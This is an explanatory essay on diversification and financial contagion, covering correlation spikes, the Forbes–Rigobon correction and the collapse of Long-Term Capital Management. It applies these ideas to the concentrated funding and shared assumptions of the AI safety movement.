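# Correlations that spike in crises: financial contagion lessons for altruistic movements

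## Diversification, correlation and the bets of the AI safety movement

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, campaigners, teachers and donors who try to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do catastrophic harm. Its members disagree about what will work, so they try many things at once. Some study the inner workings of AI models, some test new models for dangerous abilities, and others press governments for regulation. Any of these efforts may fail, but how likely are they to fail together?

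A grant, an organisation, a research programme, a policy campaign or a career can each be an *AI safety bet*, because it uses resources now and may not succeed. *Diversification* means spreading resources over several bets so that one failure does little damage overall. Investors diversify too, but this has failed to protect them in some crises. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund with positions in markets around the world, lost most of its capital within weeks of a Russian debt default. In 2007 and 2008 securities built from thousands of American home loans, many of them with the highest safety ratings, lost value together as house prices fell nationwide. In 2022 the collapse of a large cryptocurrency set off a chain of failures among crypto lenders, funds and exchanges that ended with the bankruptcy of FTX, an exchange whose founder was one of the AI safety movement's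 biggest donors.

Each crisis began with a *shock*, a sudden event large enough to affect many bets at once. *Leverage*, investing with borrowed money, made the losses worse in all three. A fund that buys $10 of assets with $1 of its own and $9 of loans loses all its own money if the assets fall by a tenth.

### Why adding bets stops helping

*Correlation* is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two outcomes move together. At 1 they move in lockstep, at −1 they move in exactly opposite directions, and at 0 they have no linear relation. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely a bet's possible results spread around their average. Its square, σ², is the variance.

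Suppose a donor splits a budget equally over n bets. Each has variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average result is then

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

We can see why by pairing every bet with every bet, including itself, which makes n² pairs. In n of these, a bet is paired with itself and contributes σ². The other n(n − 1) pairs each combine two different bets and contribute ρσ², the covariance of the two bets. Adding these contributions and dividing by n² gives the formula. Krause's *Limits to diversification* follows the same steps for shares and reaches the same limit, with the portfolio's variance approaching the covariance between holdings as their number grows.

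If the bets are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and the variance is σ²/n. *Portfolio Variance with Many Risky Assets*, a handout for a corporate finance course at the Wharton School, works through this case. Ten uncorrelated bets have a tenth of the variance of one bet and about 32% of its standard deviation (the square root of 0.1). A hundred have 10% of its standard deviation, and enough of them would remove the risk almost entirely.

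But with any positive correlation, the term containing ρ remains however large n becomes, so the standard deviation never falls below √ρ times that of a single bet.

| Correlation between any two bets | Standard deviation with 10 bets (one bet = 100%) | With 100 bets | Floor, however many bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% |

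If every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.1, a donor who spreads money across any number of them still bears at least as much risk as with ten uncorrelated bets. Negative correlations would reduce risk more than zero correlations, but many bets cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. Ten bets cannot share a correlation below about −0.11, because their combined variance would then be negative, which is impossible.

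Real shares behave much like the middle of the table. In 1977 Edwin Elton and Martin Gruber calculated the average risk of portfolios chosen at random from a pool of 3,290 securities. A single security had a standard deviation of 49% a year. For portfolios of ten the figure was 24%, and for portfolios of a thousand it was still 19%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.15.

In *Portfolio Selection*, the article that founded modern portfolio theory, Markowitz (1952) wrote that "Diversification cannot eliminate all variance". He rejected the idea that the law of large numbers would smooth out an investor's returns, because securities move together too much. For example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, since firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. In *Markowitz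 Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) later called this limit the "law of the average covariance".

The same formula applies in machine learning, where people have more control over ρ than an investor does. *Random Forests*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, describes a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The trees learn from overlapping data, so they make similar errors. To make them less alike, the method lets each tree choose from only a few random variables at every branching, which brings the typical correlation down to 0.05 or lower. In one test on recognising spam e-mail, about 200 trees would have done as well as 2,500. Beyond that number, only less similar trees could have reduced the variance much further.

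Bets are usually correlated because they share a *common factor*, an underlying cause that affects many of them at once, such as a donor's wealth or a shared assumption. The Wharton handout models a share's return as a constant, plus the market's return multiplied by the share's sensitivity to the market, plus a remainder specific to that share. In a large portfolio the remainders cancel out and the market part stays. For AI safety bets, a funder's budget could take the market's place. A research group's own bad luck (a failed experiment, a founder who leaves) averages out over a hundred groups, but a cut in the budget they all depend on does not.

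A standard deviation is still not the probability of failing together, and the two can come far apart. Take ten independent bets, each with an even chance of failure. All ten fail about once in a thousand tries. Now suppose that a shock with a probability of 10% would sink every one of them, and that in its absence each bet fails slightly less often, so that its overall chance of failure is still one half. The correlation between any two bets is only 0.11, and the standard deviation of the average rises from 32% to 45% of a single bet's. The probability that all ten fail, however, rises from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold. Anyone who looked only at the correlation, or at the record of the bets one by one, would badly underestimate the danger. (Whether someone who wants to do the most good on average should mind this is a further question, on which altruists disagree.)

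### What the movement consists of

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the movement back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans, and it turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005. In the 2010s a second movement, effective altruism, became the dominant influence. Its followers, whose movement was named by a group of Oxford academics in 2011, try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working life. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, became the main grantmaker in AI safety. It is now called Coefficient Giving, and its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

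The AI safety field is small. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at roughly a hundred organisations with a substantial AI safety programme, though this count misses many academics who work on the same problems under other names. Research groups such as Redwood Research develop ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems are untrustworthy. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Policy groups draft and promote laws, and training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced researchers. A dozen or so funders pay for most of this work.

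The AI safety movement's projects appear varied. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), which a contractor wrote after several weeks of mapping the field for MATS, mentions a project to build verification into AI chips, an academy that helps professionals from other fields change careers, a trust for research on sharing AI's economic gains, and an initiative that offers Buddhist contemplative insights to AI developers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts the field's history from 2005 to June 2026 into 18 directions and 129 actors. The outcomes of a US Senate vote and an experiment on a language model do not depend on each other. In Markowitz's terms, the movement seems diversified, like a portfolio that holds railways, mines and utilities.

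The money is much less varied. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from an online grantmaking platform, lists eight funders that gave about $566 million in 2025, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving. The figures are partly guesses, and some of the money may be counted twice, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. When bets differ in size, the sum of their squared shares replaces 1/n in the formula for uncorrelated bets. By that measure, the eight funders spread risk slightly less well than two equal funders would. The bulletin's expectations for 2026 put Coefficient Giving's share closer to half, as newer funders expand.

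The remaining funders are also less separate than their names suggest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main round of 2026, according to Manifund, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. Both men also contribute to Lightcone Commons, a new fund. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS found a similar overlap among staff. One person was listed in senior positions at four organisations, because he had been an early funder of many groups and often took a role in them.

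An investor could compute ρ from years of prices to see how much this matters. Markowitz proposed starting with past data and then correcting the estimates by judgement. AI safety bets have no daily price, and many will succeed or fail only once, so ρ has to be estimated almost entirely by judgement, which requires some account of what could make the bets fail together.

### Three ways of failing together

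Three shocks are plausible enough to plan for. A major funder could lose its money or change its priorities. A scandal could discredit the movement so badly that governments, universities and donors would avoid even the groups that had no part in it. AI progress could speed up or stall so sharply that plans made for a different pace would no longer fit. Each shock could cause *joint failure*, the failure of several bets in the same period, through a common cause, through spread from one organisation to another, or by exposing a mistake that many people shared.

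A common cause can hurt organisations that have no contact with each other. If Coefficient Giving halved its budget, a research group in London and a policy group in Washington might both dismiss staff in the same month. The defence is to draw on sources of money that do not rise and fall together, which is harder than finding more donors. A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that too much of the movement's money came from technology and cryptocurrency. Another commenter, who worked on climate grants at the charity Founders Pledge, replied that grantmakers already looked for bets with low or negative correlation, citing Sam Bankman-Fried's decision to set up the Future Fund instead of adding to Open Philanthropy's funds. The Future Fund gave the movement a second large donor, but its money depended on FTX, and its grantmaking ended when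 FTX failed in November 2022.

Spread differs in that the failure of one organisation damages another that the original shock did not touch. A lender goes bankrupt because its borrower did, or a research group cannot hire because the programme that trained its recruits has closed. Grantmaking also creates such chains. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and by November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth about $9 million. If Coefficient Giving cut its funding, the effects could therefore reach people who had never applied to it. Many economists reserve the word *contagion* for spread through links that appear or strengthen during a crisis, as when donors suddenly distrust every group that resembles the one in the news.

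Bets can fail together because they rest on the same mistaken reasoning, even without an outside event or a link between organisations. Such bets are bad from the beginning, and a shock only reveals it. *Uncorrelated Bets* calls this kind of hidden dependence "insidious" and illustrates it with GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. If thousands of donors follow its advice, their gifts all depend on GiveWell being right, even if the donors have never met. Adding more donors would reduce this dependence only if some of them made their own judgements.

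AI safety is unusually exposed to this kind of error because it gets so little feedback. An environmental group can measure carbon dioxide or water quality. Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety grantmakers have no comparable measure, since the disasters they hope to prevent are rare or have never happened. They judge grants by indirect signs of success, and they choose those signs based on theories that might themselves be wrong. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture", shaped by a few early organisations and by LessWrong, the blog where much of its thinking developed.

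That criticism goes too far if it means that everyone agrees. By Campos and Schiff's own account, one camp wants to improve language models until they can do safety research themselves, and so views the companies that build them fairly favorably. Another camp expects this to backfire and wants to pause the development of advanced AI. If one camp is wrong about how hard the problem is, the other is probably closer to the truth, so their bets offset each other on that question. But both camps assume that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that a small movement funded largely by private donations can do something about it, and their bets don't offset each other on either assumption. If the first assumption is false, the money is wasted but the world is safe anyway. If only the second is false, both bets fail and the danger remains.

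## Why measured correlations rise in a crisis

AI safety bets have no daily prices, but stock markets do, and correlations between those markets jump when a crisis begins. In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, Forbes and Rigobon (1999) calculated a correlation of 0.14 between the Hong Kong and Belgian markets from January 1996 to mid-October 1997. Hong Kong then crashed, and over the next month the correlation was 0.71. A measured correlation can rise this much even if the link between two markets stays exactly the same, so the jump alone doesn't show that the crash strengthened the link.

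### A common factor that becomes more volatile

Simplify the Wharton handout's model so that every investment is equally sensitive to the common factor, F. Each return is then F + e, where e is the investment's own remainder, unrelated to F and to all the other remainders. Two investments are linked only because both returns contain F, so their covariance is the variance of F, and their correlation is

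ρ = Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(e)).

Suppose that in calm times F has a standard deviation of 1 and each remainder has a standard deviation of 3. The correlation is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Now suppose a crisis raises F's standard deviation to about 4.6, while the remainders behave as before and each return is still F plus its own remainder. The variance of F is then about 21, so the correlation rises to 21/(21 + 9) = 0.7.

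The change hurts a diversified investor most. The standard deviation of a single investment grows 1.7 times as large, while the standard deviation of a portfolio of ten grows 3.4 times as large. Diversification had already removed most of the risk from the remainders, so even in calm times F made up about half of the portfolio's variance, compared with a tenth of the variance of a single investment.

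*Market Integration and Contagion* (Bekaert, Harvey and Ng, 2005) describes the two extremes of such a model. If the variance of the factor shrinks to zero, only the remainders move the returns, and the correlation disappears. If the variance grows without limit, the remainders stop mattering and the correlation approaches 1. A correlation therefore depends on the size of recent shocks as well as the strength of the link. If F is the budget of a large AI safety funder, its grantees will look almost unrelated while the budget is steady, even though they have depended on it since their first grant.

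### Contagion or interdependence?

Forbes and Rigobon built a test on this point. They use *contagion* only for links that become significantly stronger after a shock, and *interdependence* for links that exist at all times and that a large shock merely makes visible. The American and Canadian markets move together in good years and bad, so a joint fall need not be contagion.

How a crisis spreads affects what a rescuer should do. *The "Big C"* (Forbes 2012) explains that emergency loans only delay an unavoidable adjustment if the crisis spreads through permanent trade links, but could prevent needless damage if it spreads through panicked selling that will soon pass. A donor faces a similar choice, since a bridging grant can support a research group through a few months of panic but can't end a permanent dependence on one funder.

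To separate the two cases, Forbes and Rigobon start with a shock in one market, whose return is x, and look at its effect on another market, whose return is y:

y = α + βx + ε.

Here β is the strength of the link and ε is whatever moves y alone. Let ρ be the correlation measured during the crisis. Then ρ² is the share of y's variance that comes from x, and ρ²/(1 − ρ²) is the ratio of that part to the rest. Let δ be the proportional rise in the variance of x, so that a doubling means δ = 1. If β and the variance of ε have not changed, the ratio was smaller before the crisis by a factor of 1 + δ. Working back from the smaller ratio to a correlation gives

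ρ / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ²)).

This is the correlation the two markets would show at the old level of volatility. If the measured correlation is 0.7 and the variance of x has risen tenfold (δ = 9), the square root is about 2.4 and the corrected correlation is about 0.3. So two markets that had a correlation of 0.3 in calm times would reach 0.7 without any contagion. Rigobon (2016), in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, calls a tenfold rise common in such episodes.

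Earlier researchers had not made this correction. Lee and Kim, whom Forbes and Rigobon cite, found that the average weekly correlation among twelve major markets rose from 0.23 before the 1987 crash to 0.39 afterwards, and took this as evidence of contagion. Forbes and Rigobon tested three crises with and without the correction. For each crisis, the last column of the table gives one pair of markets and its correlation over the full period, then during the crisis, then during the crisis after correction.

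| Crisis | Other markets tested | Significant rises, uncorrected | Significant rises, corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 | US and UK: 0.21, 0.65, 0.50 |
| Mexican devaluation, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 | Mexico and Argentina: 0.40, 0.86, 0.50 |
| Hong Kong crash, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 (Italy) | Hong Kong and Netherlands: 0.35, 0.74, 0.40 |

They repeated the tests with daily and weekly returns, other dates, other starting points for the Asian crisis, and local currencies. In the Asian crisis, the corrected count was usually zero or one and never exceeded four. They concluded that there had been "no contagion, only interdependence", and that the real puzzle was why such different markets move together so much in ordinary times.

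The correction clearly removes most of the apparent jump, but it is much less certain that it removes all of it, because a crisis is short and a correlation estimated from a few weeks of prices is very imprecise. The Mexican crisis period in the test lasted less than two weeks, and many of its corrected correlations have standard errors close to 0.5, so only an enormous change could have counted as significant. The corrected correlation between Hong Kong and France doubled in 1997, from 0.30 to 0.60, but the increase was still not statistically significant.

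### The assumptions behind the correction

The formula is exact only if turbulence spreads from market x to market y without feedback and no unobserved shock hits both markets at once. Forbes and Rigobon state both conditions and cite preliminary work by Rigobon suggesting that violations made little difference to their results.

Bekaert and colleagues object that the correction does not work when there are common shocks, and the F + e example supports this objection. The variance of each investment in that example rose from 10 to 30, so δ = 2. The formula adjusts the measured correlation of 0.7 to 0.49, but the correlation at the old volatility was 0.1. An analyst who trusted the adjusted figure would conclude that the link had become much stronger, although it had not changed.

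The error can also go the other way. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005), in *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'*, argue that the finding of no contagion came from arbitrary and unrealistic restrictions on the variance of country-specific shocks. Suppose that two markets have a correlation of 0.5 in calm times, with half of each market's variance coming from a common factor. In a crisis, the variance of the common factor rises tenfold, and so does the variance of the shocks specific to the first market. The measured correlation rises to 0.67, and the formula lowers it to 0.28. The true figure is still 0.5, so the link could have strengthened considerably without the test detecting it. For the Hong Kong crash, Corsetti and colleagues report that existing tests could not reject interdependence for 16 of 17 countries, while their own method found contagion in at least five.

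Bekaert and colleagues instead estimated how strongly each country's market responded to the US market and to its own region, letting these sensitivities change over time. On this approach, contagion is the correlation between markets that the model leaves unexplained. This leftover correlation did not increase significantly within Latin America during the Mexican crisis, but it clearly increased within Asia during the Asian crisis. They add, however, that a model that allowed more fully for volatility rising in falling markets might explain the Asian result without contagion.

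Rigobon's review, written seventeen years after the original paper, is more cautious than the paper was. He admits that his own definition of contagion has shifted, and he considers the line between contagion and interdependence tenuous because it depends on which links a researcher thought to include. Forbes's definition has changed too. In 2012 she used the word for any spread of an extreme negative shock from one country to another, including through permanent links. According to Rigobon, most economists do accept the narrower term "shift-contagion", for cases where shocks spread more intensely during a crisis than before it.

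Even this is hard to detect, because there are more unknowns than measurements. Two markets that influence each other involve four unknowns: the strength of the influence in each direction and the variance of each market's own shocks. Their returns provide only three measurements, two variances and a covariance. If the links stay constant, comparing a calm period with a crisis adds three measurements but only two unknowns, the shock variances during the crisis, so an economist can solve for the links. But this assumes that the links did not change, which is the point in dispute. Testing whether they changed requires a different assumption, for example that only one country's own shocks became more volatile. Rigobon knows of no satisfactory method that both measures the links and tests whether they are stable.

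An investor who lost money in Hong Kong and Amsterdam in the same week was hurt just as much whether economists classed the loss as interdependence or contagion. But the classification matters for prediction, because if the links were there all along, someone could in principle have found them before the crisis.

### Falling markets and rising markets

If volatility alone raised correlations, and markets were equally volatile in both directions, correlations would increase as much during big rises as during big falls. Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, checked this with monthly returns on American and foreign shares from January 1970 to June 2017. The correlation between the two was 0.87 in the worst 1% of months for American shares and −0.17 in the best 1%. Holding foreign shares therefore gave investors almost no protection in a crash and reduced their gains in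 a boom.

The worst 1% of 570 months is fewer than six months, too few for a stable estimate. Page and Panariello therefore used every month but gave the most weight to the most extreme ones. Even so, about two dozen months account for nearly all the weight in each of the two figures, so both are rough estimates.

They also simulated normally distributed returns with the same average correlation, and found that correlations fell by the same amount towards both extremes, because months chosen for their similar large losses leave little common variation to measure. Selection alone would therefore have lowered the correlation at the bad end, yet it was 0.87. But the asymmetry does not prove that links strengthen in bad times. Bad news may raise market volatility more than good news does, and Bekaert and colleagues point out that a factor model with this feature would by itself generate what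 look like "contagious bear markets".

Page and Panariello found the same asymmetry for real estate, corporate bonds, emerging-market shares and all seven hedge fund styles they examined, including funds designed to be market-neutral. Corporate bonds show how a fixed contract can produce it. While a company is healthy, its bondholders receive a set payment and have little reason to care about its share price. When the company nears default, they expect to be left with whatever its assets are worth, so the bond starts to behave like a share, even if it looked safe through many smaller shocks.

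Holding more kinds of assets did not help much in 2008. Page and Panariello cite Leibowitz and Bova, who followed a portfolio spread over US shares and bonds, foreign shares, emerging markets and real estate. Its sensitivity to the US stock market rose from 0.65 to 0.95 during the crisis, and it underperformed a mix of 60% US shares and 40% US bonds by 9 percentage points.

Still, Page and Panariello call the saying that "all correlations go to 1" in a crisis "both an oversimplification and an exaggeration". Government bonds are the main exception. When American shares fell sharply, US Treasury bonds tended to rise, as frightened investors moved their money into them. This protection depends on what causes the fall. When the trouble starts in the bond market, shares can fall too. In the 1970s and 1980s, when inflation and interest rates drove the markets, shares and bonds mostly moved together.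 Any supposed source of protection should therefore be judged by which shocks it protects against. A second funder whose fortune comes from a different industry would help if the first one's industry collapsed, but perhaps not if both funders lost interest in AI safety after the same scandal.

Reported returns on directly held property and private companies are in effect moving averages of the true returns. This averaging hides much of their common movement with the stock market and makes them look steady, which is partly why large investors have bought so many of these assets. Page and Panariello conclude from earlier work that the diversification advantage of such assets is almost entirely illusory. Similarly, an AI safety project, which has no market price, will look steadier and more independent of other projects if it reports to its funder once a year than it would if someone could observe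 its prospects every day.

### Tail dependence

An ordinary correlation averages over all periods, so it can miss what happens in the worst ones. *Tail dependence* is the tendency of two outcomes to be extreme together. For losses, we measure it using the probability that one investment has a return in its worst fraction q, given that the other has a return in its own worst fraction q. If this probability approaches a limit above zero as q shrinks towards zero, the two investments are tail dependent.

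If two investments have normally distributed returns and a correlation below 1, the chance that a severe loss in one is matched by an equally severe loss in the other falls toward zero as the losses become more extreme. With a correlation of 0.5, if one investment has a month bad enough to occur only once in 20, the other has a 24% chance of an equally bad month. The chance is 13% for a once-in-100 month and about 5% for a once-in-1,000 month. An investor who assumes normal returns is therefore assuming that diversification works best in the worst months, whatever correlation below 1 they use.

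Real markets don't seem to behave this way. Hartmann, Straetmans and de Vries, whose work Page and Panariello summarise, found that currencies crash together more often than a normal distribution would predict. In *A New Approach to Measuring Financial Contagion* (2000), Bae, Karolyi and Stulz used daily returns from emerging markets in the 1990s and defined contagion as extreme returns that coincide more often than linear models can explain. This avoids judging a crash by a statistic dominated by ordinary days, but it leaves far fewer observations because crashes are rare.

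### Ten projects and a rare shock

The difficulty is greatest for bets that either succeed or fail. For example, ten projects might each have a 20% chance of failing in a normal year, independently of the others. Each year also has a 2% chance of a shock, which raises each project's chance of failing that year to 90%. New projects replace the failed ones, so every year begins with ten.

Averaged over all years, a project's chance of failure is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 21.4%. The probability that two given projects both fail is 0.98 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.81, or 5.54%, so the correlation between any two projects is only about 0.06. With ten projects, the standard deviation of the average result is 39% of a single project's, compared with 32% if the projects were uncorrelated. Most people would conclude from these numbers that the portfolio is well diversified.

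Yet the probability that all ten projects fail in the same year is about 0.7%, and almost all of it comes from the shock years. If the projects failed independently, each with the same 21.4% chance, the probability would be about one in five million. The shock makes it some 35,000 times more likely that all ten fail together.

Pairwise correlation compares only two projects at a time, so it doesn't show how likely many are to fail together. If one project has failed, the chance that a particular second one has failed rises only from 21% to 26%, because the first failure was probably ordinary bad luck. But if nine have failed, there has almost certainly been a shock, and the tenth has a 90% chance of failing too.

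Even a careful donor who measures the correlation over a decade will probably not find the long-run figure of 0.06. There is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that a decade contains no shock. In such a decade, about two projects fail each year for unrelated reasons, and the true correlation within those years is zero, so the donor will probably measure something near zero. If one shock occurs, that year's failures push the measured correlation up to roughly 0.22.

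Ten years without a shock is weak evidence that shocks are rare. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only annual probabilities above about 26%. To rule out anything above 2%, a donor would need almost 150 years without a shock, and the AI safety movement is about 25 years old. It has also had a shock, when FTX failed in 2022. But one shock in ten years is compatible with an annual probability anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%, and the failure of a crypto exchange is little evidence of how often scandals or sudden changes in AI progress will occur.

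Investors have far more data and still run into this problem. Chua, Kritzman and Page, using data up to February 2008, found that mortgage-backed securities (bonds that pay out from pools of home loans) were among the few assets that seemed to become less correlated with shares in falling markets. Page and Panariello's longer sample includes the last quarter of 2008, when these securities fell along with other assets. Estimates from calm years also misled the managers of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the analysts who judged how many home loans would default together.

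Past outcomes are most useful for measuring how strongly each bet responds to a factor that has already moved. For example, if a funder has raised and cut its budget several times, an analyst can see which grantees grew and shrank with it. Past outcomes are much less useful for estimating how far that factor could move next, and they contain no information about links that form only under stress.

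Investors usually have to infer the links between markets from prices, but many of the links between AI safety bets are written down, so a donor can find them before a crisis. A research group's accounts, for example, show how much of its income comes from Coefficient Giving. They don't show which groups a nervous university would drop after a scandal, or which research plans depend on the same guess about the pace of AI. To find those links, a donor has to ask what each bet would need to survive a particular shock, then count how many need the same thing.

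## Copied trades and forced selling at Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

The managers of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) looked for hidden links between their bets and assumed that the links were stronger than their data suggested. They still lost 44% of the fund's capital in August 1998, on trades as different as oil shares, interest-rate contracts and company mergers. The link between many of these trades was that banks and other hedge funds had made them too.

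John Meriwether started Long-Term Capital Management in 1994 with several traders from the celebrated bond group he had led at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won Nobel prizes for their work on pricing financial instruments. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (Edwards, 1999) reports that investors earned 19.9% after fees in 1994, more than 40% in each of the next two years and 17.1% in 1997. At the end of 1997 the partners saw fewer opportunities, so they returned $2.7 billion to investors, which left $4.8 billion in the fund. They apparently kept their trades at the same size, so each remaining dollar of capital supported more borrowing.

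### The Royal Dutch and Shell trade

*Arbitrage* (MacKenzie 2006), a book chapter based partly on interviews with the fund's partners and their rivals, describes one of LTCM's simplest trades. Until 2005 the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell had two parent companies with separate shares. Under a 1907 agreement, Royal Dutch received 60% of the group's net cash flow and Shell Transport 40%, so both shares were claims on the same income. Yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than this split implied, apparently because investors were taxed differently on dividends. LTCM expected a change in British tax law to shrink the premium, so it bought Shell Transport shares and borrowed and sold Royal Dutch shares, planning to buy them back later.

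The fund's profit or loss depended almost entirely on the premium. Suppose it bought $100 of Shell and shorted $100 of Royal Dutch. If the oil price fell and both shares lost a fifth of their value, it would lose $20 on Shell and gain $20 on Royal Dutch. It would make about $8 if the premium disappeared and lose about $8 if the premium rose to 17%.

A gain of $8 on $100, perhaps after years of waiting, is too small to attract investors, so LTCM borrowed heavily. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the US government's main report on the affair, put the fund's assets at more than 25 times its capital.

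Other positions depended on the gap between the yields of American mortgage securities and government bonds, on oddities of the Italian bond market, on the shape of Japanese interest rates, or on whether particular companies would merge. Little in the economy connected these. In five years of data, the correlations between positions were typically 0.1 or lower. Meriwether told MacKenzie that the fund assumed correlations of about 0.3 in its risk calculations to be safe. Another partner, Richard Leahy, said that they jumped to around 0.7 during the crisis. These are recollections from interviews, so they are approximate, but we can put them into the variance formula for ten equal bets.

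| | Correlation | Standard deviation of ten equal bets (one bet = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed before the crisis | 0.1 | 44% |
| Assumed for safety | 0.3 | 61% |
| During the crisis | 0.7 | 85% |

At a correlation of 0.7, ten positions spread risk less well than two independent ones. The portfolio's volatility rose from 44% to 85% of a single position's, and the safety margin covered less than half of that increase.

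Correlation can't explain the whole loss. The fund's risk model implied that its value would vary by about 14.5% a year, or roughly 4% a month. Changing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would raise the monthly figure to about 6%, but LTCM lost 44% in one month. Besides moving together, the individual positions must have moved much further than the partners thought possible.

### How rivals copied the trades

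Meriwether's group already had imitators when it was at Salomon. Richard Roll, who ran research on mortgage securities at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie that rivals watched what the group bought and adjusted their own models to fit. If a rival's model showed little profit in a security Meriwether had bought, the rival would change the model until it showed a large one.

The copying seems to have increased once LTCM's profits became public. Managers at other firms asked their traders, "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" In January 1998 a new fund called Convergence Asset Management raised $700 million in a month from investors who had failed to get into LTCM.

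LTCM tried to keep its positions secret and avoided using the same bank for both halves of a trade, but a bank that saw one half could often guess the other. Many traders also found the same opportunities independently. The Royal Dutch/Shell trade, for example, was well known before LTCM existed. MacKenzie calls the result a "superportfolio", a set of partly overlapping positions spread over many firms. No other firm held everything LTCM held, but together they held much of it.

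Being copied probably helped LTCM at first. When other firms bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch, they pushed down Royal Dutch's premium, so the fund made its profit sooner. But copying also made new trades harder to find, which is partly why the partners returned so much money to investors in 1997.

### Salomon's exit and Russia's default

The first big seller was Salomon itself. Travelers, the financial group that had bought the bank in 1997, announced on 7 July 1998 that it was closing Salomon's American arbitrage desk, which had lost about $200 million that year. Managers handed the desk's holdings to another department, which sold them quickly because it did not have to answer for losses on the sales. Costas Kaplanis, then Salomon's head of global arbitrage, told MacKenzie that the sales caused losses for Salomon and for all the funds with the same trades.

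On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and let its currency fall. LTCM had little money in Russia, but Credit Suisse lost about $1.3 billion there, and traders with Russian losses began selling other holdings to satisfy their banks. On 21 August LTCM lost $550 million when interest-rate trades in America and Britain went wrong and two companies cancelled a merger it had bet on.

The partners had expected such losses to be self-limiting. If the Royal Dutch premium rose, the trade became more attractive, so new money should have come in and pushed the premium back down. Instead, almost all the arbitrageurs seem to have cut their positions. Much of this was *forced selling*, which is selling required by lenders, investors or risk limits, at whatever price is available. Hedge-fund managers knew that many investors would leave after a loss of about 15%. Lenders wanted more collateral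 as prices fell, and some banks ordered their traders to sell once a measure of risk passed a set limit.

Other managers sold simply because they were uneasy. One large British bank gave up a trade that would probably have made money if the bank had held it to the end. Each sale moved prices against the remaining holders and pushed more of them towards selling. At times the Royal Dutch premium exceeded 17%.

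Oil shares and British interest rates could become correlated because a firm that lost money on one sold its position in the other, which caused losses at firms that held only the second. This fits the narrow definition of contagion, since the selling created a link that was nearly absent from five years of prices. But the firms' holdings already overlapped before the crisis, and a complete list of who held what would have shown it.

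### A run on the fund

At the end of August LTCM still had $2.3 billion of capital, and its trades looked more profitable than ever. If it had held the Royal Dutch/Shell trade until the premium vanished in the spring of 2001, it would have recovered the loss and made a large profit. Its investors could not have forced it to sell by withdrawing their money, because they had agreed to leave it in the fund for at least three years.

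On 2 September, Meriwether sent LTCM's investors a letter reporting the August loss and inviting them to invest more. According to Merton, the letter was on the internet five minutes later. Fear that LTCM would fail began to damage the fund. It held a small amount of "hurricane bonds", through which insurers pass on the risk of storm damage. These fell 20% on the day of the letter, although the risk of hurricanes had not risen.

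LTCM and its trading partners exchanged collateral every day, based on the market value of their contracts. When there were few trades, that value was partly a matter of opinion. A bank that expected LTCM to fail had good reason to choose the value least favourable to the fund, because it could then collect more collateral before the failure. LTCM had sold options, contracts that become more valuable when share prices look volatile, and one banker said his bank had valued them at the highest volatility it could. These demands for collateral were a *run*, a rush to withdraw money before others do. Eric Rosenfeld, another LTCM partner, estimated that the unfavourable valuations cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

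By 23 September the fund was close to default. LTCM had calculated that its default would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion in total. Sudden sales of its holdings could have done wider damage. Tepper and Borowiecki (2014) concluded that such sales particularly threatened the markets for bank funding and share-price volatility. Encouraged by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund. The previous owners kept about $400 million. The new owners sold the portfolio gradually, finishing in December 1999.

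### How falling prices and scarce funding reinforce each other

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2008), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, model the loop mathematically. In the model, traders buy from people who need to sell before other buyers arrive. The traders borrow most of the purchase price and pay the rest, called the margin, from their own capital. Their total margin across all positions can't exceed that capital.

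Suppose traders at this limit lose one more dollar. If the margin is m dollars per share, they must sell 1/m shares. If other investors buy D more shares for every dollar the price drops, the sale lowers the price by 1/(Dm) dollars.

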